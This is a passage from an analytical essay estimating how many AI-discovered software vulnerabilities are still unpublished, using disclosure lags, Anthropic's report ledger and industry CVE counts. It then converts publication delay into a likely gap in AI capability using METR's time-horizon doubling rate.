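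N = n / F(a)

The twelve cards give rough values for F. Five had a public notice within 30 days, nine within 60, ten within 90 and all twelve within 150. The next table applies these shares to 50 published findings of each age.

| Age of the findings | Share expected to be public | Published | Estimated total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 42% | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| 60 days | 75% | 50 | 67 | 17 |
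| 90 days | 83% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 150 days | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The correction matters most for the newest findings, which are the most informative about current models, but it is also least precise for them. For example, if only three of the twelve cards had been public within 30 days, the first total would be 200 instead of 120.

The calculation assumes that the twelve findings are typical, that lags do not change over time and that every finding becomes public within 150 days. The last assumption is clearly false, because the twelve include only findings that Anthropic has revealed. The 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May are a better guide to how many findings stay unpublished. At least 164 days later, maintainers had patched at most 39% of them, or 52% if a third of the unreviewed ones were duplicates or withdrawn.

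A second factor can represent this. If q is the share of findings that become public within about five and a half months, and F now describes the timing of only those findings, the estimate becomes

N = n / (q × F(a))

For 50 published findings that are 60 days old, the estimated total is about 128 with a q of 52% and about 171 with a q of 39%, compared with 67 without q. These totals are probably still too low, because both values of q are upper limits for Anthropic's reports and a patch does not always come with a notice. They also cover only findings that someone reported. In November, Anthropic had almost 33,000 more candidates than reports, but an unknown share of those are false alarms or duplicates.

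Disclosure deadlines are a poor substitute for measured values of F. Under the 90-day rule, details of every report from before 22 May should have been available by late August, so a reader relying on the rule would have wrongly made no correction in November. Relying on the shorter limits that take effect in January could lead to the same mistake, because Anthropic describes them only as targets.

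The count can be corrected only for findings that will eventually come out. As with bug bounty reports, no average lag can account for findings that stay private permanently. Anthropic announced more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in February but described only three, and Malcolm wondered about the other 498 or so. An average lag for the three described would cover less than 1% of the set, and nobody could tell whether the rest were delayed or permanently private.

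Stating what share of a known set became public within a fixed time is more useful. For example, "At most 52% of the reports had a patch after 164 days" remains true whatever happens to the remaining reports. But calculating the share requires a published total, which few AI developers and almost no security firms provide.

### A check from CVE totals

Industry-wide counts of serious vulnerabilities provide a check that depends very little on Anthropic's ledger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and the Linux project. In June 2026 the count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement. Of the twelve ledger findings above, only the OpenSSL flaw is in software from an organisation on Epoch's list.

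The timing fits a lag of two to three months. June began 55 days after the 7 April announcement and ended 84 days after it. Many Glasswing partners had access some weeks before the announcement, so some of their findings could have been older.

But the date of a peak depends on when people searched as well as how long publication took. If a large vendor began scanning in May and fixed the flaws within 30 days, its CVEs would also have appeared in June. The number of vulnerabilities that the Glasswing companies disclosed had already nearly doubled in March. The CVE data are therefore better evidence that many findings were awaiting publication in April than that a typical finding took two months to publish.

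The increase is large enough to suggest that most AI findings are not credited to AI. If June's total was 3.5 times the old record, 71% of it (2.5/3.5) was above that record. If AI systems found only half of that excess, they would account for about 36% of the month's serious CVEs. By comparison, records that credit an AI system made up 2.6% of all CVEs published in the first ten months of 2026. The two percentages cover different records and periods, so the difference does not measure how many credits are missing, but missing credits are the most obvious explanation for such a large gap.

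Epoch thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, but that more people may also have been looking for bugs. Publicity about Mythos Preview could have prompted vendors to hire testers, review old reports or finish repairs they had put off. If so, some of June's CVEs may describe flaws that people had known about for months or years.

Changes in release schedules could have shifted CVEs between months. Oracle, which is on Epoch's list, added monthly releases in the spring, so fixes that would have waited until July could come out in June. Vendors may also have rated flaws as more serious because they expected AI-assisted attacks. A temporary backlog would produce a peak and then a fall, while a lasting improvement in discovery should keep the total high. Several more months of data would help to distinguish these explanations.

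CVE records can appear later than the advisories for the same flaws. Mastodon published its advisory for the related Claude finding on 20 May, but OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026) dates the CVE record to 24 June, 35 days later. A monthly count based on CVE records would place that flaw in June instead of May. Mastodon is not one of Epoch's 21 organisations, and larger vendors usually publish the record with the advisory, so this delay probably explains little of the increase.

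### From days to capability

A delay matters more when AI systems are improving quickly. If an ability doubles every d months, then after a lag of L months current systems are ahead of the public evidence by a factor of

2^(L/d)

METR gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months for models' "time horizon" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The next table uses this doubling time and, for comparison, an assumed one of 8 months.

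| Lag | Factor if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 months | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 2.8 |

A well-handled finding takes about two months to become public, and the c-blosc2 and FreeType flaws took about five. If five-month-old public evidence shows a model completing tasks that take a person 10 hours, the best current model could probably handle tasks of about 26 hours. If the evidence were a year old, the estimate would be about 100 hours.

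METR's figure comes mainly from software tasks. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that people can complete under timed conditions and that researchers can score consistently, and programming has many of these. Searching source code for flaws is fairly similar to programming. Breaking into a defended company is less similar, because the attacker may not know whether a step has worked and the defenders can respond. A doubling time measured on hacking tasks would therefore be a better basis for the conversion. The 8-month column shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. At 12 months, the results under the two assumptions differ by a factor of 3.6.

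The formula also assumes steady improvement, while particular skills can improve suddenly. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. No plausible doubling time would predict such a jump over a two-month delay. A time horizon 2.6 times as long also does not mean 2.6 times as many successful attacks.

When the question is what AI systems can do, L should be the capability lag, which ends with the first case that outsiders can check and link to an AI system. For Mythos Preview, this lag was shorter than most of those above. The nginx flaw became public on 24 March, 28 days after Anthropic's staff first had the model, with a fix that credited Claude. If that credit was visible the same day, outsiders then had evidence that some Claude model could find a serious flaw in a major web server. They learned which model 14 days later, when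 Anthropic announced it. Over the full 42 days, or 1.4 months, METR's doubling time gives a factor of only 1.3.

That small factor applies to finding flaws in open-source code, where one maintainer who responds quickly is enough to produce public evidence. Attacks on defended companies mostly happen under confidential contracts, so there may be no first public case from which to calculate L.
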